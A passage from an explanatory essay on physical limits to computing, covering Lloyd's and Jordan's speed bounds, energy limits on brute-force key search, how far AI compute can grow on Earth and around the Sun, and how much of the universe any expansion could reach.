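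Nobody could run Lloyd's computer as described, because it is in effect a contained nuclear explosion. Errors alone would probably make it fail. The machine has to send a record of each error out through its surface, and even if it radiates as fast as its temperature allows, it can tolerate only about one error in 10^10 operations. Radiating that fast, it would take in and give off about 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output, through a surface the size of a paperback.

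A one-kilogram computer made of ordinary matter is easier to imagine. If each atomic nucleus stored one bit, it would hold about 10^25 bits. Lloyd estimates that the natural forces between nuclei and electrons could drive about 10^15 operations per bit per second, or 10^40 operations per second in total. Physicists have already stored bits on single atoms. Getting data in and out would be a problem, since reading even 10^23 bits through one channel at 10^12 bits per second would take thousands of years.

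At the other extreme, Lloyd considered squeezing the kilogram into a black hole. Its top speed would not change, but its memory would shrink to 3.8 × 10^16 bits, about five petabytes. The black hole would evaporate in around 10^-19 seconds, after at most 10^32 operations. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, now doubt that anyone could compute this way. A black hole performs far more operations in its lifetime than it has bits of storage, so a one-kilogram hole could hold the record of its own errors only if it made no more than about one error in 10^15 operations. It may also scramble its output so thoroughly that decoding the answer would be harder than solving the original problem.

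### Jordan's loophole

These speed figures assume that each logical operation changes the computer's state to one fully distinguishable from the one before. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, showed that a quantum computer does not need such a change for every operation.

Jordan's computer uses one set of quantum bits to hold the data and another as a clock, which records the step of the program the machine has reached. Because the clock is a quantum system, it can be in a blend of many positions at once, and Jordan spreads it over a stretch about as long as the program itself. The program therefore needs idle steps added at each end. At the start, every position in the blend falls among the first idle steps, so the calculation has not begun. The blend then moves through the program like a wave, and once it lies entirely within the idle steps at the far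 end, every position in it corresponds to a finished calculation.

Until the wave has moved by its own width, the machine's state overlaps with its earlier state, so a measurement could not reliably tell them apart. Over the whole run, the machine passes through only about three fully distinguishable states, however many steps the program has. The Margolus-Levitin bound still holds, but it limits the number of distinguishable states, which no longer depends on the number of steps. In the first version of the design, the number of steps per second per unit of energy grows in proportion to the program's length. In one worked example, a program with twice its own length of idle steps on each side gives the right answer at least 88% of the time.

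The steps happen in the right order, even though the timing of each is very uncertain, because the uncertainties are correlated. If one step comes late, so do the steps after it.

Jordan concludes that energy alone does not cap computing speed, but thinks it unlikely that unlimited speed is physically possible. A limit on how densely a machine can pack its bits, together with the limit on how fast signals travel, would restore a cap. An operation on two neighbouring bits takes at least as long as light needs to travel between them. Atoms in a solid are roughly a quarter of a nanometre apart, and light covers that distance in about 10^-18 seconds. A kilogram containing 10^25 atoms, with one bit on each, therefore can't exceed about 10^43 operations per second. That is a thousand times Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter and tens of millions of times below the limit from energy.

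A computer made of something denser than atoms could beat that figure, and the limit on density would then have to come from gravity. A region is thought to hold at most about 10^69 bits per square metre of its surface. Jordan is wary of deriving a top speed from this number, because at such densities it may no longer be clear what it means for a bit to be in a particular place. A limit on the strength of the forces between bits might also restore a cap on speed. No one knows whether Jordan's design could tolerate noise, as a real machine would have to.

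The Margolus-Levitin bound therefore still holds as a theorem about how fast a system can change. Lloyd's limit of 5 × 10^50 still holds for any computer that reaches a new distinguishable state at each step, as every computer in ordinary use does. As a limit on all possible computers, it depends on extra assumptions about density and signal speed, and it is uncertain by many orders of magnitude. This uncertainty matters less than its size suggests, because people use such limits to rule out calculations whose number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

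### Searches too large for any computer

A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit for the Earth's 4.5-billion-year history, would process about 10^92 bits. More generous rounding gives 10^93, and a problem that needs more than 10^93 bits of processing is called "transcomputational", according to *Transcomputational Problems*, a blog post on the theory of computation.

Even small problems can reach that size. Suppose you want to find the best combination of 310 items by checking every subset. Each item is either in or out, so there are 2^310 subsets, or about 2 × 10^93. At one bit of processing per subset, the Earth-sized computer would have checked about a twentieth of them by now. A 100 by 100 grid of black or white squares has far more possible patterns, 2^10,000, or about 10^3,010.

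Every additional item doubles the work, so an error in the speed limit would barely change the conclusion. If the true limit were ten billion times higher than Bremermann's, the same computer could handle only 33 more items. An extreme example is a computer as wide as the Earth that holds the most information gravity is thought to allow and changes every bit 10^43 times a second. In the Earth's lifetime it would make about 7 × 10^143 changes, too few to go through all the subsets of 480 items. So Jordan's loophole would not make it possible to finish searches like these.

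Encryption keys are a more practical example. A cipher with a 256-bit key has 2^256 possible keys, about 10^77, and an attacker who knows no better method has to try them one by one. Suppose that just counting that high erased one bit per count. At 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of empty space today, each erasure would release at least 2.6 × 10^-23 joules of heat, for a total of at least 3 × 10^54 joules. The Sun would take about 2.5 × 10^20 years to give off that much energy, and it will burn for only about 10^10 years.

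The cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularized this argument in a 1996 textbook. Schneier (2009) repeats it in *The Doghouse*, with slightly different figures, to mock a company selling a cipher with a 49,152-bit key. Schneier estimates that the energy from a year of sunlight could drive a 187-bit counter through all its values, and that the energy from the light and debris of a typical supernova could do the same for a 219-bit counter. Schneier wrote that trying every 256-bit key would require computers made of "something other than matter".

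Goldberg (2001), writing on a cryptography mailing list, objected that reversible computing undoes Schneier's argument, and in principle this is right. Adding 1 to a number can be undone by subtracting 1, so a counter needn't erase any information. The speed limit doesn't rule out counting to 2^256 either, because an Earth-mass computer running at Bremermann's limit would finish in under two and a half minutes.

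In practice, a reversible computer still has to erase some memory to correct errors. Reilly and Lloyd point out that the blank memory needed for this grows in proportion to the number of steps, however rare the errors are. With one error in a million steps, counting to 2^256 at 2.7 kelvin would still use about 5 × 10^15 years of sunlight. To do it with one year of sunlight, a reversible counter could make no more than about one error in 10^22 steps. Building such a reliable counter would be extraordinarily hard, but that difficulty isn't a law of physics, so a 256-bit key is almost certainly safe against plain counting but not strictly guaranteed to be.

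Physical limits protect shorter keys much less. Counting to 2^128 at room temperature would release at least 10^18 joules of heat, about 1% of the electricity the world generates in a year. Testing a key takes far more than one operation, and real chips release far more heat than the minimum, so Schneier can reasonably call a 128-bit search impossible, but that is a judgement about engineering rather than a limit set by physics.

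A quantum computer can search a list in a number of steps proportional to the square root of its length, using a method Lov Grover found in 1996, so it could find a 256-bit key in roughly 2^128 steps. Those steps have to run one after another. At 10^15 steps per second, Lloyd's rate for bits in ordinary matter, they would take about 10^16 years, and dividing the search among a million machines would make it only a thousand times faster.

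### Problems with a shortcut

We can use a ceiling on operations to rule out solving a problem only if we also know how many operations the problem needs. In 1962 Bremermann gave chess as one example of a hopeless search, because it has about 10^120 possible sequences of moves. The Earth-sized computer would need some 10^37 years to go through them, so finding the perfect move in every position by enumeration is still hopeless. But a program can win without doing that, as IBM's Deep Blue did in 1997 against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It examined about 200 million positions a second, looked a limited number of moves ahead and used rules of thumb to judge the positions it reached. Later programs play far better while examining fewer positions.

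*Transcomputational Problems* describes several ways to avoid an exhaustive search. One is a better algorithm. Testing whether a large number is prime by trying every possible divisor soon becomes hopeless, but other methods easily test numbers with hundreds of digits. Before running a first program to move a knight around a chessboard so that it visits every square once, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak worked out that trying every move would take about 10^25 years. Sometimes an approximate answer is good enough, or the cases that come up in practice have a structure that makes them easier than the general problem. Bremermann similarly concluded that progress on such problems would have to come from ingenuity, because speed alone would never be enough.

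The number of possible keys sets only an upper limit on how hard a cipher is to break. Cryptographers work largely by looking for shortcuts, and AI systems now find them too. For example, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that two years of expert review had not broken. In about 60 hours, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a previously unnoticed symmetry in the mathematics behind HAWK. This cut the expected number of steps needed to break the smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack.

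The model also attacked weakened versions of established ciphers. These ciphers scramble a message in repeated rounds, and researchers test them by removing some of the rounds. For AES-128, the most widely used, the model made the best attack on 7 of the 10 rounds between 200 and 800 times faster. The attack is still completely impractical because it needs the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing. For LEA, a cipher for small devices, the best earlier attack on 13 of the 24 rounds took 2^86 steps, while the new one runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, notes that attacks that can be run in full are easy to verify, since anyone can check that the code recovers the key. Theoretical speed-ups are harder to check, and Anthropic reports that two researchers spent nearly a month confirming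 the one for AES.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced a more serious finding. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the new US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Without the details, outsiders can't tell how many steps the attacks save. The weaknesses existed before anyone found them, and finding them didn't change the heat needed to try every key one by one.

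To show that a superintelligent AI could never solve a problem, we therefore need both a physical limit and a proof that no shortcut exists. Such proofs are hard to find, but *Transcomputational Problems* cites one by the computer scientist Larry Stockmeyer, about circuits that decide whether formulas in a certain logical language are true. Any circuit that can handle every formula of up to 640 characters must have more gates than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no AI will ever build one out of atoms. However, a much smaller program might still give the right answer for every formula that anyone ever writes down.

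## How far AI computing can grow before physics stops it

AI systems in 2026 are still many orders of magnitude below the limits on erasing bits. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill estimated the size of this gap in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, a research group that studies how the world might handle advanced AI.

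Forethought's note measures growth in effective compute, which treats better software as if it were extra hardware. If a new training method gets the same result with half the FLOP, effective compute has doubled. Forethought estimates room for about 12 orders of magnitude of growth from software, 6 from better chips, 5 from more electricity on Earth and another 9 from capturing all the Sun's light, for a total of 32. It deliberately leaves out regulation, money and other human constraints.

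### From today's chips to Landauer's limit

The chip figure follows from Landauer's limit, which allows about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule at room temperature. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers to get one 8-bit result erases at least 8 bits, because 16 go in and 8 come out. Forethought allows a little extra for intermediate results and rounds to 10 erasures per FLOP, so the limit is about 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Forethought estimates that current chips reach about 10^13 FLOP per joule, a factor of three million (6.5 orders of magnitude) below the limit.

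That baseline still holds in 2026. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, specifies that a 100-megawatt site filled with its new Vera Rubin systems can perform 7 × 10^20 FLOP per second at 8 bits, or 7 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. At 4 bits it reaches 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. These are peak rates, and real programs fall well short of them.

Ten erasures per FLOP is optimistic. An ordinary 8-bit multiplier contains 64 AND gates. If each gate discards its inputs, they alone erase about 76 bits, which lowers the limit to around 4 × 10^18 FLOP per joule. Reaching ten would require circuits that un-compute their intermediate results, so a fairer range for the remaining efficiency improvement is 5.5 to 6.5 orders of magnitude. Fully reversible computing could exceed that range.

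In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated how energy-efficient chips made with CMOS, today's standard technology, could become. They assumed that each transistor switch would use between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules. That is roughly 10 to 350 times Landauer's minimum, because ordinary chips need high energy barriers to work reliably and recover none of the signal energy. They also assumed 30 to 3,000 switches per 4-bit FLOP.

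Wires use a lot of energy too, because a chip has to charge a wire to send a bit along it. Ho and colleagues list the energy needed to fetch one bit from a chip's main memory as about 5 trillionths of a joule. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes around 500 times as much energy as doing arithmetic on it. Shrinking transistors helps little, because the energy needed to charge each millimetre of wire has barely changed in fifteen years.

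"Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors" gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit FLOP per joule for the limit, which could easily be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. That is about 207 times the efficiency of NVIDIA's H100, a leading chip in 2023. Compared with a whole Vera Rubin site, the limit is roughly 180 times as efficient at 16 bits and 340 times at 4 bits. The present technology could therefore become a little over two orders of magnitude more efficient. The other four orders of magnitude would need something different, such as optical links, computing inside the memory, or logic that recovers its signal energy.

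The efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At that rate, chips would reach the limits of present methods in about 16 years and Forethought's Landauer figure in about 45.

### Electricity and sunlight

Forethought estimates that AI uses 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity and could use 100 times that share. It also estimates that solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would let AI's energy use on Earth grow about 300,000-fold, or roughly 5 orders of magnitude.

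The earlier figure for AI's share of the world's electricity is already out of date. Gartner forecasts that data centres will use 565 terawatt-hours (trillion watt-hours) in 2026, with AI servers taking 31% of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware*. Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* puts data centres' 2024 use at 415 terawatt-hours, about 1.5% of the world's electricity. AI servers therefore now use about 0.6%, or nearly 1% with a share of the cooling. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* (2026) describes a Stanford report with a similar result, that AI data centres were drawing about 29.6 gigawatts (billion watts) by late 2025.

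Growing to between 10% and 30% of electricity use would be a 10- to 50-fold increase for AI computing. That cuts the total possible growth on Earth to between 4.5 and 5 orders of magnitude.

The solar step is physically possible but would take an enormous area of panels. A fifth of today's electricity use, multiplied by 3,000, is about 1,900 trillion watts. Sunlight at ground level averages about 185 watts per square metre over day and night, so panels that convert 20% of it would need an area equal to a third of the world's land. If the rest of the economy's electricity use grew by the same factor, the panels would cover half of the Earth's entire surface, land and ocean.

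The Sun gives off about two billion times as much light as reaches the Earth, which accounts for the final 9 orders of magnitude. Using all that light would take a Dyson swarm, a vast set of solar collectors orbiting the Sun.

A room-temperature computer running on the Sun's entire output could erase at most about 10^47 bits per second. At 10 erasures per FLOP, that is 10^46 FLOP per second, about 23 orders of magnitude above the very roughly 10^23 that today's AI data centres could manage between them. Forethought's figures for chips and energy add up to only 20 orders of magnitude, mainly because its factors end with AI using about half a percent of the Sun's output.

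### Software

The largest entry, 12 orders of magnitude from software, depends least on physics. Forethought starts by estimating that the human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP while a person grows up and learns. It guesses that training a future model, GPT-6, will take 10^29 FLOP. If each FLOP were as useful in the model as in the brain, training would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning.

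The brain is not the limit either. People spend little of their lives on focused study, the quality of what they learn from varies, and evolution could not redesign the brain from scratch. Davidson and Houlden estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that such factors add 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. This brings the total to 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

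Training runs have turned out much smaller than that guess. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that recent frontier runs used around 10^26 FLOP. If a model trained with that much compute matched a human, it would be only two orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning, and the midpoint would fall from 12 to 9.

Software must have some limit, because a fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs. But nobody knows how good the best program would be, so the figure for software could be much further off than the figures for hardware.

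| Source of growth | Forethought, orders of magnitude | With 2026 figures | What the figure rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | about 9 | Guesses about how well the brain learns |
| Chips, present methods | 2 | 2 to 2.5 | Engineering estimates |
| Chips, up to Landauer's limit | 6, including the 2 above | 5.5 to 6.5 | A physical limit and an assumed number of erasures |
| Electricity on Earth | 5 | 4.5 to 5 | Sunlight and land |
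| The rest of the Sun's light | 9 | 9 to 11 | The Sun's output and AI's share of it |

### Has hardware already hit a wall?

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist known for making AI models run on fewer bits, thinks that hardware progress is nearly over. In the essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he argues that people who expect superintelligence treat computing as abstract and forget that a computer has to move data. Smaller transistors reduce the time and energy that arithmetic takes, but they do much less to reduce the time and energy needed to bring numbers together from distant parts of a chip. According to Dettmers, engineers could easily build a chip that performs 10^19 FLOP per second, but the memory could not supply numbers fast enough to make that speed useful.

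Dettmers also says that the performance per dollar of graphics processors (GPUs, the main type of AI chip) peaked around 2018. Since then, he argues, gains have come from improvements that manufacturers can make only once, such as faster memory and the moves from 32-bit numbers to 16, 8 and then 4 bits. He expects gains from better racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027. Each further step in AI ability takes exponentially more resources, and in the past better chips supplied much of the increase. Without better chips, he expects scaling to continue for one or two more years.

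The claim about 2018 does not fit the data. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the AI chips bought at the end of 2025 delivered 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as those bought in early 2023, a rise of about 49% a year. Epoch measures performance in bit-operations, usually the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each, so switching to shorter numbers should not by itself raise the figure. NVIDIA projects that Vera Rubin will produce up to ten times as much AI text per megawatt as its previous system. That is a vendor's best case, and some of the gain comes from whole-rack engineering, which Dettmers expected to keep bringing improvements for a little longer.

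Dan Fu of the cloud company Together AI replied to the general argument a week after Dettmers published it. In Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu points out that leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' peak FLOP, and running a finished model often uses less than 10%. Better software could therefore get several times more computing out of existing chips. But much of the unused capacity is idle because data arrives too slowly, as Dettmers argues, so recovering it depends on solving the memory problem.

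Even if Dettmers were right about the next few years, his argument would apply only to chips that work like today's and would not change Landauer's limit. His point about diminishing returns is stronger, because a million times more computing does not make an AI a million times more capable. GPT-4, which passed professional exams, used roughly 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent page. If each further tenfold increase brings a similar improvement, the millionfold increase available from chips alone would bring a larger improvement than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

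### The brain as a yardstick

Jacob Cannell also argues for a nearby limit in the forum post *Brain Efficiency*, on the grounds that the brain is already close to the practical limits on energy efficiency. If he is right, machines that matched the brain's efficiency would have little room left to improve, and AI would advance more gradually afterwards. If the brain were instead six orders of magnitude from the limits, such machines could keep improving for about two decades at the historical pace, and AI might compress those decades into a much shorter time.

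Cannell's argument rests on reliability and wiring. Switching a bit quickly and reliably takes about 50 times Landauer's minimum energy. Moving bits also takes energy for every micrometre they travel, in nerve fibres as in copper wires. The brain uses less of this energy by storing memories in its synapses, the connections between neurons, where it also computes.

A reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, argues that the laws of physics require neither energy loss. A machine can use a lot of energy to hold a bit securely without losing all of it when the bit is erased, and thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. Cannell answered in the comments that he meant ordinary irreversible computers, which do lose that energy, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. With that qualification, his claim is an estimate of what engineers can do with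 familiar technology, and it doesn't change the limit set by Landauer's principle.

The physicist Jess Riedel also doubts that the brain comes close to Landauer's limit. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), he gave the example of biological systems that move billions of molecules to communicate about five bits.

If a person performs 10^24 FLOP over 30 years of learning, the brain runs at about 10^15 FLOP per second. It uses around 20 watts, so it gets about 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, which is about four times the 4-bit figure for a Vera Rubin site. But the limit that Ho and colleagues estimated for ordinary chips is nearly 100 times higher than the brain's figure, and Landauer's limit is about 600,000 times higher. Estimates of the brain's FLOP vary by several orders of magnitude, which could eliminate the 100-fold gap but almost certainly not the gap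 to Landauer's limit.

Matching the brain's efficiency may not matter much. Commenters on *Brain Efficiency* compared this to flight, where a bird goes further per calorie but a plane has access to far more energy and gets there first. Ho and colleagues calculated that five years of electricity for an H100 would cost about $3,000, against $30,000 for the chip, so an AI could be much less efficient than a brain and still be cheap to power. A 100-megawatt data centre already draws as much power as five million brains. People may be more limited by energy. Dettmers argues that human intelligence has reached a physical boundary because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support two larger brains.

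### Waste heat

All the energy a computer uses ends up as heat. In a modern data centre, as Ostrovsky describes, liquid flows through metal plates attached to the chips and passes the heat to water, which releases it outdoors. But the planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space.

Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts. Spread over the Earth's surface, this is 0.04 watts per square metre, which is tiny next to the 240 or so that the Earth absorbs from the Sun. If people used a thousand times as much, and none of it came from sunlight, the extra heat would be about 40 watts per square metre, about ten times what doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would trap. To radiate 280 watts per square metre instead of 240, the Earth would have to warm by about 10 degrees Celsius. The actual warming would be greater, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps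 heat.

At 2% growth a year, energy use would take about 350 years to rise a thousandfold. At 30% a year, which some forecasters think an economy run by AI and robots could reach, it would take 26 years. AI's power use is growing even faster. Ostrovsky reports that data centres' power needs have roughly doubled every year. If AI started from 30 gigawatts and kept doubling, it alone would use a thousand times today's total energy supply after 19 or 20 years. Nobody expects the trend to last that long, but it shows how quickly exponential growth would reach this limit.

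The limit applies to energy that would not otherwise have warmed the Earth. Fossil fuels, nuclear fission, nuclear fusion and power beamed from space all add heat. A solar panel on the ground mostly uses sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway, and the electricity turns into the same heat slightly later. A dark panel on bright sand absorbs more sunlight than the sand would, so covering half the planet with panels would still change the climate.

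If people accepted an extra watt of waste heat per square metre of Earth's surface, and all of it came from AI, AI could use 5 × 10^14 watts. At Landauer's limit and 10 erasures per FLOP, that would allow about 10^34 FLOP per second, some 11 orders of magnitude more than today's AI data centres. With today's chips, it would allow only about 17,000 times as much computing as now. Waste heat therefore limits computing powered by fusion or fission on Earth, but the limit is distant if chips become far more efficient.

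### Data centres in orbit

Computers in space would not warm the Earth, but they would have to radiate away all their heat, because a vacuum has no air or water to carry it off. A surface at T kelvin radiates at most σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10^-8. A good radiator at 300 kelvin gives off about 410 watts per square metre from each side, or 830 from both. A 100-megawatt data centre would therefore need around 120,000 square metres of radiator, about 17 football pitches, plus slightly more to offset heat from the Sun and the Earth.

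Hotter radiators can be much smaller. NVIDIA lists an inlet temperature of 45 °C for Vera Rubin's cooling, and radiators at that temperature would need only about 96,000 square metres. Solar panels for the same data centre would need more space, about 330,000 square metres if they turned 22% of the sunlight into electricity, so heat does not rule out orbital data centres. The harder questions are what it would cost to launch the equipment and how anyone would repair it.

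Cooling the computer lowers Landauer's minimum but increases the radiator area needed for the same number of erasures per second. Halving the temperature halves the minimum heat from each erasure, but it also cuts the heat that each square metre can radiate to a sixteenth. The same radiator then supports only an eighth as many erasures per second. The best temperature therefore depends on whether sunlight or radiator material is scarcer, with scarce sunlight favouring colder radiators.

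Plans for orbital computing, such as SpaceX's plan for a million satellites, are well ahead of the hardware. Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 specs breakdown* reports that NVIDIA has announced a Vera Rubin module for space, with 25 times the AI computing power of an H100, and that six partners are working with it. NVIDIA had not set a shipping date. Moving the 30 gigawatts of AI computing that existed on the ground in late 2025 into orbit would take about 36 square kilometres of radiators at 300 kelvin.

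### A limit for the whole future

Leaving the solar system would enormously raise the limit on computing, but there would still be a limit. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman calculated the most computing any civilisation could ever do in a universe whose expansion keeps accelerating, as ours seems to. Galaxies beyond a certain distance, called the horizon, recede so fast that no signal they send now will ever reach us.

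One estimate assumes a shell of self-replicating machines that spreads outwards at nearly the speed of light, turning the matter it finds into radiation and beaming it home. Only an eighth of the volume inside the horizon is close enough for a round trip, and the expansion of space stretches the returning light, which reduces its energy by another factor of eight on average. That leaves 1/64 of the energy inside the horizon, or roughly 3.5 × 10^67 joules. Correcting for the matter in today's universe would about double this.

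Accelerating expansion also fills space with faint radiation, at about 3 × 10^-30 kelvin. A computer can't get colder than that without spending energy on refrigeration. Krauss and Starkman divided the 3.5 × 10^67 joules by Landauer's minimum at this temperature and found that a civilisation could process at most 1.35 × 10^120 bits in its whole future. They found that if the distant machines did the computing and sent home only the answers, the total would be about a sixth as much, because each machine has a limited time before the expansion cuts it off.

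Krauss and Starkman concluded that Moore's law can't continue for more than 600 years. Their limit of 1.35 × 10^120 bits is about 2^399, and 399 doublings at 18 months each take 599 years. This count starts from a single bit. AI chips already process something like 10^31 bits a year, so from today we would reach the limit in about 440 years, or about 290 years if computers never got colder than empty space is today. The result assumes that the force driving the universe's expansion stays constant. If it strengthened over time, the limit would be much lower.

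Anyone who stayed near the Sun would reach a limit to growth sooner. Today's AI hardware is 23 orders of magnitude below that limit. Closing the gap would take about 115 years if computing doubled every 18 months, or about 51 years if power kept doubling and chips kept getting 40% more efficient every year. Both estimates depend on assumed growth rates, which physics alone doesn't determine.

Over the next few years, the growth of AI computing depends on power stations, chip factories and money. Ostrovsky projects that AI data centres in the United States could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if current trends continue, nearly as much as the 120 gigawatts that all of American industry used on average in 2025. Later, much would depend on robots. *The industrial explosion*, a forum post about AI and the physical economy, argues that AI could first make human workers far more productive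 by directing them, but that once human labour became the limit, further growth would require machines to replace them. Software could improve faster because it needs no new factories. If AI takes over AI research and sets off rapid improvement in software, Davidson and Houlden think there is about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress happens in less than one. Their estimate comes from a model of how research effort turns into better algorithms.

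Growth could also stop long before any of these ceilings. Forethought names diminishing returns and regulation as possible reasons. For example, the world could choose to hold AI at 100 gigawatts, which is more than 15 orders of magnitude below the Sun's total power output.

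## How far and how fast anything can spread through space

The Sun's light limits only a civilisation that stays near the Sun. Krauss and Starkman's ceiling on all future computing also counted the energy of distant galaxies, but the speed of light and the expansion of space limit how many of those galaxies anyone can reach. A light year is the distance light travels in a year, and the nearest star beyond the Sun is 4.2 light years away, so nothing that leaves today can get there before 2031. Crossing our galaxy takes at least 100,000 years. Most other galaxies will stay out of reach no matter how long a traveller keeps going.

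### The affectable universe

Galaxies move apart because the space between them stretches. Gravity holds smaller things together, so planets, galaxies and the Local Group (our galaxy and its 54 or so companions) keep their size. Cosmologists track the stretching with a scale factor, a, which is 1 today and will be 2 when the distances between far-apart galaxies have doubled. Dividing a distance by the scale factor gives the comoving distance, which stays almost the same for any two distant galaxies as the actual distance between them grows.

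Light always moves at the same speed through the space around it, but it covers less comoving distance each year as space expands. When a is 2, light covers only half a comoving light year in a year. In the long run, distances will double about every 12 billion years, so light will cover half as much comoving distance in each doubling period as in the one before. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on never exceeds 2, and similarly the comoving distance a signal can cover has an upper limit.

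A signal sent today can reach only places that are now within about 16.5 billion light years. *The Edges of Our Universe*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2021), calls this region the affectable universe and estimates that it holds about 20 billion galaxies. *Cosmological horizons* (Re Fiorentin and Re Fiorentin, 2025) puts the limit at 16.59 ± 0.18 billion light years.

We can see much further than we can ever affect, out to 46.4 billion light years, because the light now arriving from the most distant regions set out when they were much closer. The affectable universe therefore contains less than 5% of the galaxies that we can observe. It includes some galaxies more than about 14.4 billion light years away, which are already receding faster than light. Our signal can still reach them because the space it has already crossed keeps stretching, which carries it further from us.

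Each year the limit of the reachable region moves inwards by about one light year, and about three galaxies, or one in five billion, become permanently unreachable. By Ord's figures, a delay of a million years would put 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of reach, 100 million years 2%, and a billion years about 20%. After about 150 billion years, only the Local Group would still be reachable. Even at the speed of light, travelling to half of the galaxies now within reach would take 30 billion years, and travelling to 99% of them would take 100 billion.

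### If dark energy is not constant

These figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, always has the same density. Whether it does depends on w, its pressure divided by its energy density. The density is proportional to a^(−3(1+w)), where a is the scale factor, which measures how much space has expanded (Davis 2026, *The Expanding Universe*). If w is −1, the exponent is zero and the density never changes. If w is above −1, the density falls as space expands, and if w is below −1, it rises.

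As long as w stays between −1 and −1/3, the expansion keeps accelerating and the number of reachable galaxies remains finite. If w rose above −1/3 and stayed there, the expansion would slow, and a signal could eventually reach any galaxy. Ord doubts this would give anyone unlimited resources, because most matter may have decayed before a traveller arrived. If w stayed below −1, the scale factor would reach infinity in a finite time, and this "Big Rip" would pull apart galaxies, planets and finally atoms.

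Until 2024, measurements of the expansion agreed with w = −1. Astronomers make these measurements using supernovae (exploding stars of known brightness), patterns in the positions of galaxies, and the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (2026) describes how the evidence for a changing w built up. In early 2024, a sample of about 1,500 supernovae from the Dark Energy Survey gave a 2.5-sigma hint of a change. In 2025, a map of 14 million galaxies from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), combined with those supernovae and the Big Bang radiation, raised this to 4.2 sigma. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a deviation that large about once in 37,000 tries. Physicists usually wait for 5 sigma, or one in 1.7 million, before announcing a discovery.

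The evidence that dark energy changes over time has since weakened. Recalibrating the supernovae cut the significance from 4.2 sigma to 3.2, according to *Closure of averaged Einstein equations by DESI data* (2026). *Supernovae Unite* (2026), which merges two leading collections into 2,884 supernovae, reports 3.3 sigma, but only a weak preference for changing dark energy under a Bayesian test, which penalises a model for having extra adjustable numbers. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) reports 3 to 3.5 sigma from the combined data, whichever supernova collection is used, whereas *SPT-3G D1* (2026), an analysis of the Big Bang radiation, finds less than 3 sigma with two of the three collections. *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) finds no significant preference in DESI's data alone. The Dark Energy Survey's final results do not quite fit the standard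 model, as Quanta Magazine reported in *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026). Together, these results cast some doubt on constant dark energy but do not rule it out.

The expansion is still accelerating, as Lea (2026) reports in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, but it may not always do so. Cosmologists usually fit the data with the formula w = w₀ + (1 − a)wₐ. *Supernovae Unite* gives w₀ = −0.86 and wₐ = −0.60, so w is about −0.86 today and rises as the universe grows. If the formula held in the future, the acceleration would end in about ten billion years, when distances were 1.8 times what they are today, and the limit on reachable galaxies would then disappear. But the formula only summarises past observations, and no theory requires dark energy to follow it.

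Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, fitted a model in which dark energy decays. They found a 93.8% preference for a future in which dark energy turns negative, which may make the universe collapse. That percentage applies only within their model. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, describes such a collapse as a remote possibility.

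If dark energy is fading and no collapse follows, the limit of 16.5 billion light years is too low, and some of the galaxies that Ord counts as lost each year are still reachable. The limit would be too high only if dark energy grew stronger, and current data lean toward fading.

### Building the launcher

The affectable universe limits how far anything can spread, because nothing can leave it, whatever its goals or technology. That limit doesn't establish that a machine could cross even a small part of the region. In the most detailed feasibility estimate so far, from 2013, Armstrong and Sandberg worked out how a civilisation could send a self-replicating probe to every galaxy within reach.

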